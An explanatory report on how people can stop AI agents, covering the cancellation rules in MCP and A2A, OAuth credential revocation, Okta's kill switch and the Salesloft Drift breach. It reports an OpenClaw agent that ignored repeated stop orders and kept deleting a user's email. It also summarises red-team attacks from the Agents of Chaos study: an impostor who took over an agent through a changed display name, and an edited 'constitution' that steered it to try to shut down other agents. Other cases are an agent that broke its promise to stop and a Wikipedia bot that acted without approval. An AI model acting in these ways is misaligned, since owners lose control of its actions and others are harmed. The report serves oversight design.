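Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. The public account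 of the incident, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), rests on what Yue reported.

Yue's instruction to wait was a sentence in the conversation, not a real approval gate, so it protected her inbox only as long as the model could read it and followed it. A gate in the framework would have survived compaction because it would have been a software setting. Her orders to stop had the same weakness if they also reached the model as text in the conversation.

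Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version whose framework recognised more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", with or without exclamation marks. The release notes do not mention Yue, but the new phrases closely resemble her messages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three orders she typed.

However, the phrase has to be the whole message. By default, OpenClaw passes anything else the user types during a run to the model, which reads it the next time the framework calls it. Typing "stop" therefore ends the run, while typing "stop deleting my email" presumably only asks the model to stop. Users can change this setting so that any new message aborts the run. Neither method necessarily ends a background process that the agent has started. OpenClaw instructs users to ask the agent to run a command that kills the process,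 so stopping it again depends on the model.

Yue could reach the computer her agent was running on. If it had been running on a vendor's servers, she would have had to rely on whatever stop command the vendor offered. Killing the processes on the Mac mini ended the loop but could not undo any deletions her email provider had already carried out.

### A stranger who could

In the same month, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which an OpenClaw agent obeyed somebody it should have ignored. The agents in the experiment had their own email accounts, storage and command-line access, and were connected to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

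A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the researcher as Chris because of the display name and a confident tone. It agreed to shut down when asked, deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and let the impostor change its name and reassign administrative access.

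In a second trick, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added a holiday on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, Ash tried to get them to shut down. Anyone who can edit a file that an agent trusts may therefore be able to use that agent to send stop orders to other agents, possibly including other people's.

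Ash also showed that a model may agree to stop and then continue. Another researcher, angry that Ash had published their name, pressed it to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could not block incoming messages or halt its own processing. It dropped its promise to leave as soon as the real Chris told it to stay.

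This exploratory study covered a few agents with unusually broad permissions, and it cannot show how often such tricks succeed. OpenClaw was also changing quickly at the time. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and changing a display name takes no technical skill.

### Checking who gave the order

Yue was the rightful owner, but her orders failed because no software outside the model enforced them. Nor did any such software check who was speaking, so the false Chris succeeded. Fixing only one of these problems can make the other worse. If a framework halted whenever anyone said "stop", a customer could shut down the retailer's returns desk from the chat window. If it checked identities perfectly but passed the order to the model as text, the owner might still have to run to the computer. Perez notes that a sufficiently capable system may also resist or work around attempts to interrupt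 it, which is another reason not to leave the stop to the model.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that it can recognise the owner in any channel. This would have exposed the person posing as Chris, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself. It seems safer for the framework to compare them before the model sees the message. Even this works only on services with permanent IDs, and an owner may reach the same agent through Discord, email and a phone app.

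Khan instead requires every approval or rejection sent to SoundGate to carry a cryptographic code computed from a secret key, the run, the action and the answer. In Khan's test, SoundGate refused both forged approvals and forged rejections. The code proves that the sender has the key, but it can't show whether someone stole the key or pressured the manager into using it.

Demanding this much proof for every stop could be dangerous in an emergency. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press because the danger is obvious and stopping is generally safe. Pausing an agent is less safe, since it may leave a customer with a refund and no courier, but it usually does less harm than approving a bad payment or wiping the agent's memory. A retailer could reasonably let any employee pause the refund agent but require stronger proof to approve a refund, restart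 the agent or delete its files. If the false Chris had only been able to pause Ash, the real Chris could have restarted it with its memory intact.

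## What happens when a tool host is asked to cancel

Once the payment company is processing a refund, the retailer can only ask it to stop. MCP and A2A both define how to ask, but under MCP the payment company often doesn't have to report what it decided.

### Cancelling a single tool call

The retailer's framework sends each refund to the payment company over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, as a separate request with its own ID. If the refund takes a while, the payment company's server can reply with a *response stream*, a connection that stays open while the server reports progress and then delivers the result.

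To cancel the refund, the framework closes the stream without sending a message or giving a reason. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires the server to treat the disconnection as a cancellation. According to the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server should then stop work "as soon as practical" and must not send any further messages about the request.

If the server had already sent the payment instruction to the card network, the customer gets the money. If the instruction was still in a queue, the server can drop it. In both cases, the retailer sees a closed connection and gets no receipt.

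Cancellation works differently when the tool is a program on the retailer's own machine. The framework and the program exchange all their messages through one channel, so there is no separate stream to close for each call. To cancel a call, the framework must send a notification with the request's ID, and it can add a reason. The program should then stop working on the request, free any resources used for it and send no response. It may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the ID, has already finished, or cannot cancel that request.

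The program may also finish the refund and send its confirmation just before the cancellation notification arrives. MCP requires both sides to handle this gracefully, and recommends that the framework ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. Ignoring a late weather forecast is harmless, but a late refund confirmation may be the retailer's only evidence that the money has gone. It would be wise to log the response even if the agent never sees it.

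Requests are often cancelled without anyone deciding to cancel them. MCP recommends a time limit for every request, and a framework that reaches the limit should cancel the request and stop waiting. Over HTTP, a network fault has the same effect, because the payment company's server cannot distinguish a manager pressing "stop" from a router losing power.

Earlier versions of MCP let a framework reconnect and resume a broken stream, but the July 2026 version removed that feature. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the request is now lost if the stream breaks, and the framework must resend it with a new ID. If the request was for a refund that went through before the connection failed, resending it could pay the customer twice.

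### The tool's own code has to check

A server that receives a cancellation still has to pass it on to the tool. Model Context Protocol's guide to its C# software kit describes one way to do this. The kit gives the tool a *cancellation token*, an object that indicates whether the client has cancelled (it is unrelated to the access tokens that agents use to log in). When the client cancels, the kit triggers the token so that the tool can "stop work gracefully". The kit doesn't force the tool to stop, so a programmer has to write code that checks the token or passes it to other operations that check it.

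Suppose the refund tool looks up the order, runs a fraud check and then instructs the card network to pay. If the programmer wrote the tool to check the token just before the last step, a cancellation during the first two will stop the refund. If the tool never checks the token, it will still pay the customer, although the server received the cancellation and may have logged it. The retailer can't see the payment company's code, so it can't tell whether the tool checks the token.

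The tool should probably stop checking for cancellation requests once it has told the card network to refund the customer. If it quit at that point, the customer would still receive the money, but the payment company might never record the refund.

The protocol version matters too. In the C# kit's stateless mode, the cancellation token belongs to a single HTTP request and triggers when the client disconnects. In its stateful mode, which suits the sessions used in earlier MCP versions, the token lasts as long as the session, so losing one connection presumably wouldn't trigger it.

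### Long jobs and acknowledged cancellations

Some jobs take too long to keep a connection open until they finish. Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle and asks the payment company to refund 200 customers in one batch. *Tasks*, an official extension to the Model Context Protocol that Amazon's cloud division contributed, lets the payment company's server immediately return a *task*, which is a record with an ID and a status. The framework then checks the status at intervals, or *polls* it, until the job ends.

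The server alone decides whether a call becomes a task. A framework can declare that it supports tasks, but it cannot request one. If the framework doesn't declare support, the server must handle the call normally or return an error.

The retailer has to cancel a task differently from an ordinary call. The server has already answered the original request with the task's ID, so closing that connection does not cancel the task, and the extension forbids using the ordinary cancellation notification. The framework has to send a separate cancel request with the task's ID. The server must acknowledge it, but is "not obligated to actually stop the work".

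In the kettle recall, the server that receives the cancel request may be separate from the program that pays the refunds, so the server can acknowledge the cancellation while the program is halfway through the list. If the program detects the cancellation after 130 refunds, it may stop, and the task's status becomes "cancelled". If it has already sent the whole batch to a bank, it may finish, and the status becomes "completed". The status can also remain "working" for some time after the acknowledgement.

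None of these statuses reliably indicates how much money has been paid out. "Cancelled" means only that the job ended early, and in this case 130 customers still have their refunds. "Completed" includes jobs in which the tool ran and returned an error. A server may mark a task "failed" just because it expired. The server can attach a message explaining what happened, but the extension doesn't require one.

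A framework that keeps polling will normally get the final status and, for a completed task, the result. But the extension allows a framework to delete its whole record of a task as soon as it sends the cancel request. A framework that does this loses the final status, any list of the refunds that went through, and the task ID it would need to ask again. The server may also delete its own record once the task expires. After that, even a framework that kept the ID can get a task-not-found error, and the retailer might learn about the refunds from its bank statement.

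The previous version of MCP had a command for listing tasks, but the extension removed it. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the extension, explains that many servers couldn't reliably determine which tasks belonged to which caller, so a list might expose one customer's tasks to another. This is a good reason to remove the command, but removing it makes an emergency stop harder. If the retailer's framework crashes before saving its task IDs, an employee who wants to cancel everything the agent started cannot ask the payment company what is still running. Frameworks should save each ID as soon as they receive it, as the extension recommends, and keep it until the task reaches a final status, which the extension doesn't require after a cancellation.

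Chang and McCaffrey also changed what a cancel request returns. Under the earlier experimental version, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), a server had to mark the task "cancelled" before replying and keep that status even if the work ran to completion. The retailer could have seen "cancelled" beside a batch in which all 200 customers received their money. The new version returns only an acknowledgement, and the status can later change to "completed" if the work finished. Chang and McCaffrey argue that a cancel request is a signal, and that a framework that needs the outcome should request it separately.

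The new rule weakens the host's formal duty, since the old version said servers "should" try to stop the work. But it also removes a requirement that could produce false records. The new version seems better for a retailer trying to find out whether it needs to recover money, provided that the retailer's framework keeps polling.

### Cancelling another company's agent

To cancel a collection that the warehouse company's agent has accepted through A2A, the retailer sends the task's ID in a Cancel Task request. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the warehouse agent's server will attempt to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The server replies with the updated task, so the retailer learns a little more than it would from MCP's empty acknowledgement.

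The server can also reply with one of two task-specific errors. The first means the server can't cancel the task, for example because the task has already finished. The retailer then knows that it must deal with whatever the warehouse did. The second means the server couldn't find the task, and it is harder to interpret. The task may never have existed, the server may have deleted it after an earlier cancellation, or the retailer may lack permission to see it. A retailer that sends the same cancel request twice, to be safe, could therefore receive this error even though the first request worked. A2A discourages servers from distinguishing a missing task from a forbidden one, because the difference could reveal information about other customers.

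Unlike an ordinary MCP call, an A2A task continues when the client disconnects. The task doesn't depend on any connection, and several people can watch it through separate streams. If the retailer closes its stream, the warehouse agent keeps working. This protects long jobs from network faults, but an engineer used to MCP might close the connection and assume that the collection had been cancelled.

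A default setting in A2A can also delay a stop. Unless the client asks for an immediate reply or opens a stream, the server doesn't return the task until the job ends or pauses for input. The server creates the task's ID, so while the job is running, the retailer's framework may not have the ID it needs to cancel it. A2A's List Tasks command returns the tasks that the logged-in client is allowed to see, and the client can filter them by status. An employee could use it to find all the collections still in progress and cancel each one, which MCP's extension no longer allows.

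Most current products still use version 1.0 of A2A. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.0.0 for a connector that the company updated in November, but Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents a service that uses the older version 0.3.

| Type of work | How the retailer cancels | What the other side is required or expected to do | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP call over HTTP | Closes the response stream | Treat this as a cancellation and send nothing more | Nothing |
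| MCP call to a local program | Sends a notification with the request's ID | Stop if it can, though this is only a recommendation | Nothing, or a late result |
| MCP task | Sends a cancel request with the task's ID | Acknowledge the request | The final status, if it keeps polling |
| A2A task | Sends a cancel request with the task's ID | Attempt to cancel and return the updated task, or return an error | The task's current state, and later changes if it keeps checking |

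A2A agents are opaque to their clients, so the retailer may not know that the warehouse agent has already booked a courier through a third company. The Cancel Task operation doesn't require the warehouse agent to cancel the courier as well, so a van could still be on its way to the customer's house after the task is marked "canceled". According to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for its version of the operation, clients should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, so the retailer may hear about the delivery from the customer.

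### Whether cancellation has to be cooperative

Engineers can defend cooperative cancellation by arguing that nothing else would work. The payment company may have passed the commit point by the time the request arrives, and then no protocol rule can bring the money back. Only the payment company knows how far the refund has progressed. If outsiders could end its programs by force, they might leave a refund half recorded, or a malicious customer might cancel a payment after receiving the goods.

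The same design is common outside AI. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling long-running operations, describes cancellation as only a "best effort". It advises clients to check afterwards whether the operation was cancelled or completed anyway. Google developed such services for work like creating databases, which may not be safe to abandon at an arbitrary moment.

This defence is right that the retailer can't be sure a cancellation will work, because its request may arrive after the payment has been made. But that doesn't justify letting the payment company continue a refund it could still stop, or keep quiet about what it did. A standard could require a host to cancel work that hasn't begun, try to stop work in progress, and report the result, without requiring it to reverse anything.

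At least one company's system already comes close to this. Anduril, a US defence company, sells software for assigning tasks to drones and other equipment, which its documentation calls agents. In Anduril's *CancelTask*, the software immediately cancels a task it hasn't yet sent to an agent. If the agent already has the task, cancellation is cooperative, meaning the agent decides whether it can stop. It must then either update the task to a final status or report that it has rejected the cancellation and explain why.

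Anduril controls the software that passes the tasks along, while MCP has to suit thousands of unrelated companies. Some offer only weather forecasts, for which a receipt would be wasted effort, and others run old systems that cannot stop a job at all. A strict rule might lead such companies to report cancellations that never happened, much as the 2025 version of MCP sometimes required. This supports letting hosts declare which promises they can keep for each tool, but it does not justify a payment company promising nothing.

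### What a tool host could still promise

The most useful promise would be a *final receipt*. For the kettle recall, it would list the refunds the payment company had sent, those it had stopped and any it was unsure about, with a reference number for each. An ordinary MCP call over HTTP can't deliver this after a cancellation, because the server must not send further messages about the request. The payment company could instead offer a second tool that looks up refunds by order number. If the call runs as a task, the company could put the details in the task's status message. Even a complete receipt covers only what the payment company knows, so proving that every part of an agent has stopped also requires evidence from the other companies.

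A receipt is more useful with a time limit. A host might promise that, within ten seconds of a cancellation, it will either stop the work or report that it is too late to stop. Until then, the retailer's staff would know not to repeat the refund by hand. The expiry time on an MCP task isn't such a limit, because it governs how long the server may keep the record, and the server can change it while the job is running.

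Hosts could also delay the commit point. The payment company could hold each batch for a minute before paying, so a cancellation in that minute would always work. Every legitimate refund would then take a minute longer. A customer probably wouldn't notice, but a trader would notice the same delay when buying shares.

If the retailer needs certainty, the host can wait for permission rather than proceed unless it is cancelled. Both standards let a server pause for the client's input, so the payment company could do all the preparation and ask for confirmation just before it pays. If the retailer had halted its agent by then, nobody would answer and the payment would not go through. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, told the Model Context Protocol project that Supabase planned to use such requests to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The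 framework would have to send these requests to a person or an independent check, because an agent that had misread its instructions would probably confirm its own mistake.

When the work has already taken effect, the host can offer a *compensating action*, which reverses or reduces that effect. The warehouse company could promise to cancel any courier it has booked, free of charge, until an hour before the collection. Reversing a refund is harder, because it may mean charging the customer's card again, and the customer may object. Nobody can unsend an email, so the best compensating action is to send a correction.

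Compensating before getting a receipt is risky. If the retailer assumes a cancelled refund went through and charges the customer £40 to reverse it, a customer who never received the refund loses £40. The compensating action can also run twice, like any other tool call.

A host can prevent duplicates by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique code that identifies the intended action. If the payment company receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first instead of paying again. MCP's request ID can't serve as this key, because a framework that resends a lost request has to give it a new ID. The key has to be sent with the refund's other details, such as the amount. A2A gives every message an ID that the receiving agent can use to detect duplicates but isn't required to.

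The retailer's framework should create the key from the order number and the reason for the refund. If it made a new key for every tool call, the model could request the same kettle refund twice and both requests would look new. The payment company could also store the keys of cancelled refunds so that it could refuse a delayed copy of the request that arrived after the cancellation. Otherwise, the copy would restart the refund.

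Neither standard requires a tool host to offer compensating actions, a deadline for stopping or protection against duplicates. A retailer that wants them has to look for them in the payment company's documentation, or negotiate them in a contract, before it gives the agent access to the refund tool.

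## Withdrawing the agent's credentials

Even if the payment company promises nothing about cancelling refunds, the retailer can try to prevent new ones by withdrawing the agent's credentials. Unlike a stop message, this doesn't depend on the model responding correctly or on the framework working. But an agent may hold several credentials from different companies, and some keep working for minutes or months after somebody tries to withdraw the agent's access.

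### How an agent gets access

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Suppose the retailer's returns manager connects the agent to her work email. The email service shows her a page listing the permissions the agent is requesting, and she consents. The service records her consent as a *grant* and issues the agent's framework an *access token* and a *refresh token*. The framework attaches the access token to each request. When that token expires, the framework uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the manager again. An agent that works overnight needs this, but it also means that the framework can keep getting new access tokens for months after she consents once.

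*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login-standards group OpenID Foundation, treats this consent process as the main route for agents that use consumer services. Inside a company, an administrator often approves the agent instead, and the company's identity provider issues tokens for many internal tools. Other tools accept an *API key*, a long password for software, which typically works until someone revokes it.

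| Credential | Who can withdraw it | What may keep working afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's consent | The user, or the service that recorded it | Access tokens already issued |
| Refresh token | The framework that received it, or the issuer | Access tokens already issued |
| Access token | The issuer, or the framework if the issuer allows it | The refresh token, which can obtain another access token |
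| API key | The deployer's administrator at the tool host, or the tool host | Any other key to the same account |

An identity provider can withdraw only the credentials it issued. If the email service issued the tokens itself, the retailer's identity provider may have no record of them, and the manager or an administrator has to revoke them at the email service.

### What revoking a token does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard procedure. The framework sends the token to the issuer and proves its own identity. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that framework and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to offer this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

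If the retailer revokes the refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those based on the same grant. If the retailer revokes only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the framework can immediately use it to get another access token.

The issuer's reply can mislead too. The issuer reports success if it has revoked the token or if the token it received was invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that an invalid token is already harmless. However, an employee who pastes in a garbled copy during an emergency would get the same reply as if they had revoked the real token.

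How quickly an access token stops working depends on how the payment company checks it. Some tokens are reference numbers, so the payment company has to ask the issuer what a token permits each time the agent presents it. Once the issuer revokes such a token, the agent's next refund request fails, though there may be a short delay while the revocation reaches all the issuer's servers. Other tokens are *self-contained*, meaning they carry the agent's permissions and an expiry time in a form the payment company can verify by itself. This makes each request faster and lets the agent keep working if the issuer has an outage, but the payment company won't discover that the issuer has revoked the token. RFC 7009 leaves it to the two companies to arrange another way to communicate revocations.

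The usual compromise is to make self-contained tokens expire quickly. Suppose the retailer's tokens last an hour, and an employee revokes the refresh token just after the agent has obtained a new access token. The agent can keep requesting refunds for almost an hour. At one £40 refund a minute, that is nearly £2,400. With five-minute tokens the loss would be at most about £200, but the framework would have to contact the issuer twelve times as often, and an outage at the issuer would halt the agent within five minutes.

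Refresh tokens last much longer. *The New JML Gap*, a blog post by SecureAuth, which sells identity software, says they usually last 90 days or more and some never expire. If the retailer just waits for such a token to expire, an agent that somebody forgot to disconnect could keep its access for another three months.

South argues that time limits work poorly for agents because agents act so fast, and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A token valid for twenty refunds would cap the loss at £800 however long revocation took. But the payment company would probably have to keep the count, and a token with a low limit would run out during a legitimate rush of refunds, such as after the recall of a faulty kettle.

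### Signals between companies

Identity providers can also tell other services that an agent has lost its access. South describes the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard format for security alerts between companies. If the retailer deactivated its refund agent, the identity provider could alert the payment company almost immediately, and the payment company could reject a self-contained token that had 50 minutes left. A newer protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets an identity provider order a service, with a command such as "Unauthorize", to end a particular account's sessions.

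Both depend on the payment company supporting the standard and acting on what it receives. In October 2025, South still called revocation largely unsolved for agents that pass authority to one another, and presented these standards as part of a solution.

South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. An agent without valid tokens may still be registered at the payment company, and someone who controls that registration might be able to obtain new tokens. Companies already use a protocol called SCIM to delete a departing employee's accounts across many services, and a draft extension would let them do the same for agents. South recommends this deletion for an agent that an attacker may have taken over.

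### Which copies survive

An agent's credentials usually exist in more than one place. The retailer might keep a token on its own server and a copy in the vault of a company that hosts agents. Revoking the token at the issuer affects both copies equally. Credentials created separately from the original are harder to withdraw, and Surapani and colleagues note that an agent's helpers may hold independent credentials.

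Suppose the refund agent wants to let a helper agent look up addresses but not issue refunds. It can use *token exchange*, asking the issuer for a new token with fewer permissions. The extra request takes time, but the issuer takes part in every handover, which makes the helper's token easier to revoke later. If that token is self-contained, it may still work after being revoked, until it expires.

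Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the refund agent create the restricted token itself, without contacting the issuer. The helper can then restrict it further and pass it to another agent. This is fast and suits agents that interact only briefly, but the issuer may not know which agents hold tokens. South finds "no clear, immediate mechanism" for passing a withdrawal of access down the chain. If the returns manager withdraws the refund agent's access, the helpers' tokens may keep working until they reach their own limits.

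Tool hosts may also hold credentials that the agent never sees. An MCP server that searches the retailer's sales records, for example, has to log in to the sales database. MCP covers the agent's login to the server, but in late 2025 it did not fully standardise the server's login to services behind it, so many developers devised their own methods. If the retailer gave the tool host an API key to the database, revoking the agent's token stops the agent from calling the tool, but the host's key still works and could be used by a scheduled job or by someone who stole it. The retailer has to revoke the key at the database.

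SecureAuth describes a similar problem that arises when an employee leaves. The company's identity provider disables the employee's account and notifies the connected services. But an agent on the employee's laptop may have stored a refresh token from GitHub, and it can exchange that token at GitHub for a new access token without contacting the identity provider. The agent keeps its access until GitHub ends the grant. SecureAuth has a commercial interest in this warning, but the mechanism follows from how OAuth works.

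### Okta's kill switch

Okta, an identity provider with more than 20,000 customers, sells a product for managing agents. When it announced the product, Okta said it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent misbehaved, and called this a "kill switch".

A support article by Okta describes a slower procedure, in which an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server, which is the system that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger any of these steps automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for their staff.

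Withdrawing an agent's credentials takes several steps because the agent gets its access in several steps. According to Okta's *AI agents*, a person signs in through the linked application, the agent exchanges proof of that sign-in for an intermediate pass, and it may then exchange the pass for an access token to a particular tool. Disabling the last step can affect other agents. In October 2026, Okta (2026) began letting customers put several tool servers behind one authorization server. If the retailer disabled that authorization server to stop the refund agent, it would presumably cut off every other agent that used those tools.

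Okta's logout command doesn't clear every token. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* lists the cookies, access tokens and refresh tokens that the command clears, but leaves each app to manage the tokens that the app itself issued. It also lists custom authorization servers, which companies set up to protect their own tools, but marks no case in which the command clears those servers' tokens, so they apparently have to be cleared separately.

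Deactivating an agent's record does not affect its stored credentials. According to Okta, an administrator can deactivate one of the agent's cryptographic keys only if the agent has at least two. Deleting the agent from Okta leaves it in place on the platform where a developer built it, so its loop may keep running and trying to use its tools.

In December 2026 Okta added a faster way to shut off agents that reach their tools through its Agent Gateway, a proxy that checks every tool call. When an administrator deactivates one of these agents, the gateway refuses its requests, usually within seconds, even if its access tokens are still valid. This largely solves the problem of self-contained tokens, but only for calls that go through the gateway. If a developer had also given the refund agent an API key for the payment company, the agent could bypass the gateway and keep issuing refunds.

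Someone also has to decide to deactivate the agent. Okta's programming interface includes a deactivation command, which a retailer could probably connect to its own fraud alerts. A false alarm would then shut down the returns desk without anyone checking the alert first.

### The Drift cut-off of August 2025

One of the largest public examples of credential withdrawal involved stolen tokens rather than a misbehaving agent. Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, runs on businesses' websites. Those businesses could connect it to Salesforce, which stores their sales records, and to other services. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

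According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. BeyondMachines puts the number of victims at over 700 organizations (*Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations*).

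On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. The revocation required no action from customers, but an administrator at each one had to log in again to restore the connection. Salesloft reported no further malicious activity.

However, the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August, revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. The email tokens had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the first tokens were revoked.

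Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves, inside each service. The stolen records also contained other credentials, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers had searched the records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

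Salesforce then went further on its own authority, disabling Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August and all other Salesloft products' connections by that evening (Salesforce, *Security Advisory*, 2025). The other connections stayed off until 7 September, although Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) reported no sign that attackers had misused them.

During those ten days, Salesloft's customers could still email and phone their sales contacts, but their activity no longer appeared in Salesforce. They couldn't import Salesforce records or use Salesloft's forecasting pages, and automated rules that relied on Salesforce updates did not run. Before Salesloft turned each customer's connection back on, its staff had to help reconcile two sets of records that had changed separately. Drift's customers lost more, because Salesloft took the chatbot offline on 5 September and restored it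 on 16 September, with some connections to other services following later. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* describes hundreds of disrupted integrations and a surge in support requests.

Losing their credentials didn't stop Salesloft's AI agents, which kept working throughout the cut-off with data they had already copied. One agent, for example, continued to summarise sales deals from the last copy it had received, so it was working from old information.

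In hindsight, Salesforce disconnected many customers who were in no danger. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the attack, later found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application and confirmed that the application's systems were separate from Drift's. Salesforce did not have these findings on 28 August, but it knew that Google had just discovered a second set of stolen tokens.

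Salesloft's earlier decision to let customers reconnect Drift looks riskier. It asked them to reconnect as soon as it had revoked the old tokens, but Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September. Anyone who reconnected in the first week may have put a new token into a system the attackers could still reach. Salesloft has reported no theft through the new tokens.

### Limiting the damage to other work

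Withdrawing a credential disrupts the most other work when several programs share it. If the refund agent, the stock system and the accounts department all use the same API key for the payment company, revoking it stops all three. South notes that agents often act with a user's own credentials, and services then can't distinguish the agent from the person, so the retailer might have to lock out the returns manager to stop her agent. South recommends tokens that name both the person and the agent, which would let the retailer withdraw the agent's authority without affecting the manager's. Separate credentials give staff more to renew and track, but they seem worth the effort for any agent that can spend money.

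A company can also test a withdrawal before making it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to set a rule that blocks new tokens for agents across an organisation, and advises first running it in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. A retailer might learn from such a test that an agent it was about to cut off also booked the warehouse's deliveries.

In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the business software company ServiceNow, argues that the response should depend on the risk. Pitre would pause and investigate an agent that had only stopped producing results, but would "pull the plug" if an attacker had tricked an agent with authority to offer 10% discounts into offering 100%. ServiceNow sells software that maps which business processes rely on each agent and can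 reduce an agent's permissions. The retailer could similarly let its agent keep reading orders but remove its permission to issue refunds. This only works if the tool host offers separate permissions for reading orders and issuing refunds, and if someone has worked out beforehand what the agent needs.

Revoking a token can also disable the retailer's other controls. The retailer's framework needs valid credentials to ask the warehouse agent to cancel a collection, or to check how many refunds in a batch have gone through. If an employee revokes the only token first, those requests fail, while work that the other companies accepted earlier may continue. When the agent has misread its instructions, it is probably better to end its loop, send the cancellations, save the results and then revoke the token. If the token has been stolen, however, waiting gives the thief more time to use it. The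 retailer can avoid this choice by keeping a second credential that only staff can use, provided the tool host allows that credential to view and cancel the agent's work.

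## What tool hosts, websites and cloud companies can refuse

A tool host can refuse an agent even when the agent's credentials are valid. The payment company runs the program that sends refunds, so it decides whether and when a refund passes the commit point. It can block a refund even if the model has misread its instructions and the retailer's framework has failed to hold the refund back. But it controls only its own systems, so an agent it refuses is still running and can try another tool.

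### A tool host's own stops

| Stop | What the payment company could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a call | Refuse any refund larger than the original payment | A wrongful £40 refund looks the same as a correct one |
| Limit the rate | Accept at most 30 refunds an hour from the agent | The first 30 still go through, and a legitimate rush has to wait |
| Require confirmation | Hold each refund until a member of the retailer's staff approves it | Staff may approve requests without reading them |
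| Delay the action | Queue each refund for an hour before paying | Every customer waits an hour longer |
| Block an account or address | Refuse all requests from the retailer's account or server | The retailer can't check on earlier refunds either |
| Take the service offline | Switch off refunds for all its customers | Businesses that did nothing wrong lose the service |
| Restore from backup | Put back records that the agent deleted | Changes since the last backup are lost, and money doesn't come back |

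The host enforces these stops, but customers often have to set them up. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* explains how a customer can write a policy that blocks agents from using any tool that can change the customer's live systems. An administrator can also restrict MCP across an organisation or limit an API key to particular services. Google's systems apply these rules to each request, regardless of what the model was told or has forgotten. Customers are also responsible for enabling and configuring data recovery, and those who don't may have nothing to restore.

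Rate limits protect the host as well as the customer. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had sent its services millions of automated requests. Hundreds of thousands went to the Wikidata Query Service, which uses a public database of facts to answer questions, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. A host usually counts requests per account or per address, so a large group of agents using many addresses can overload a service while each address stays under the limit.

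Blocking an account is simpler, but it leaves the agent free to act elsewhere. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the volunteer community approves. TomWikiAssist, an agent run by the technology executive Bryan Jacobs, wrote articles without that approval. When editors questioned it, the agent said it had never applied, and an administrator blocked it (IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*). The agent also filed a conduct complaint against the human editors and blogged about the experience, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Wikipedia's administrators could only stop its edits there. Stopping the agent altogether required Jacobs or a company whose services it depended on.

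### What an infrastructure host can switch off

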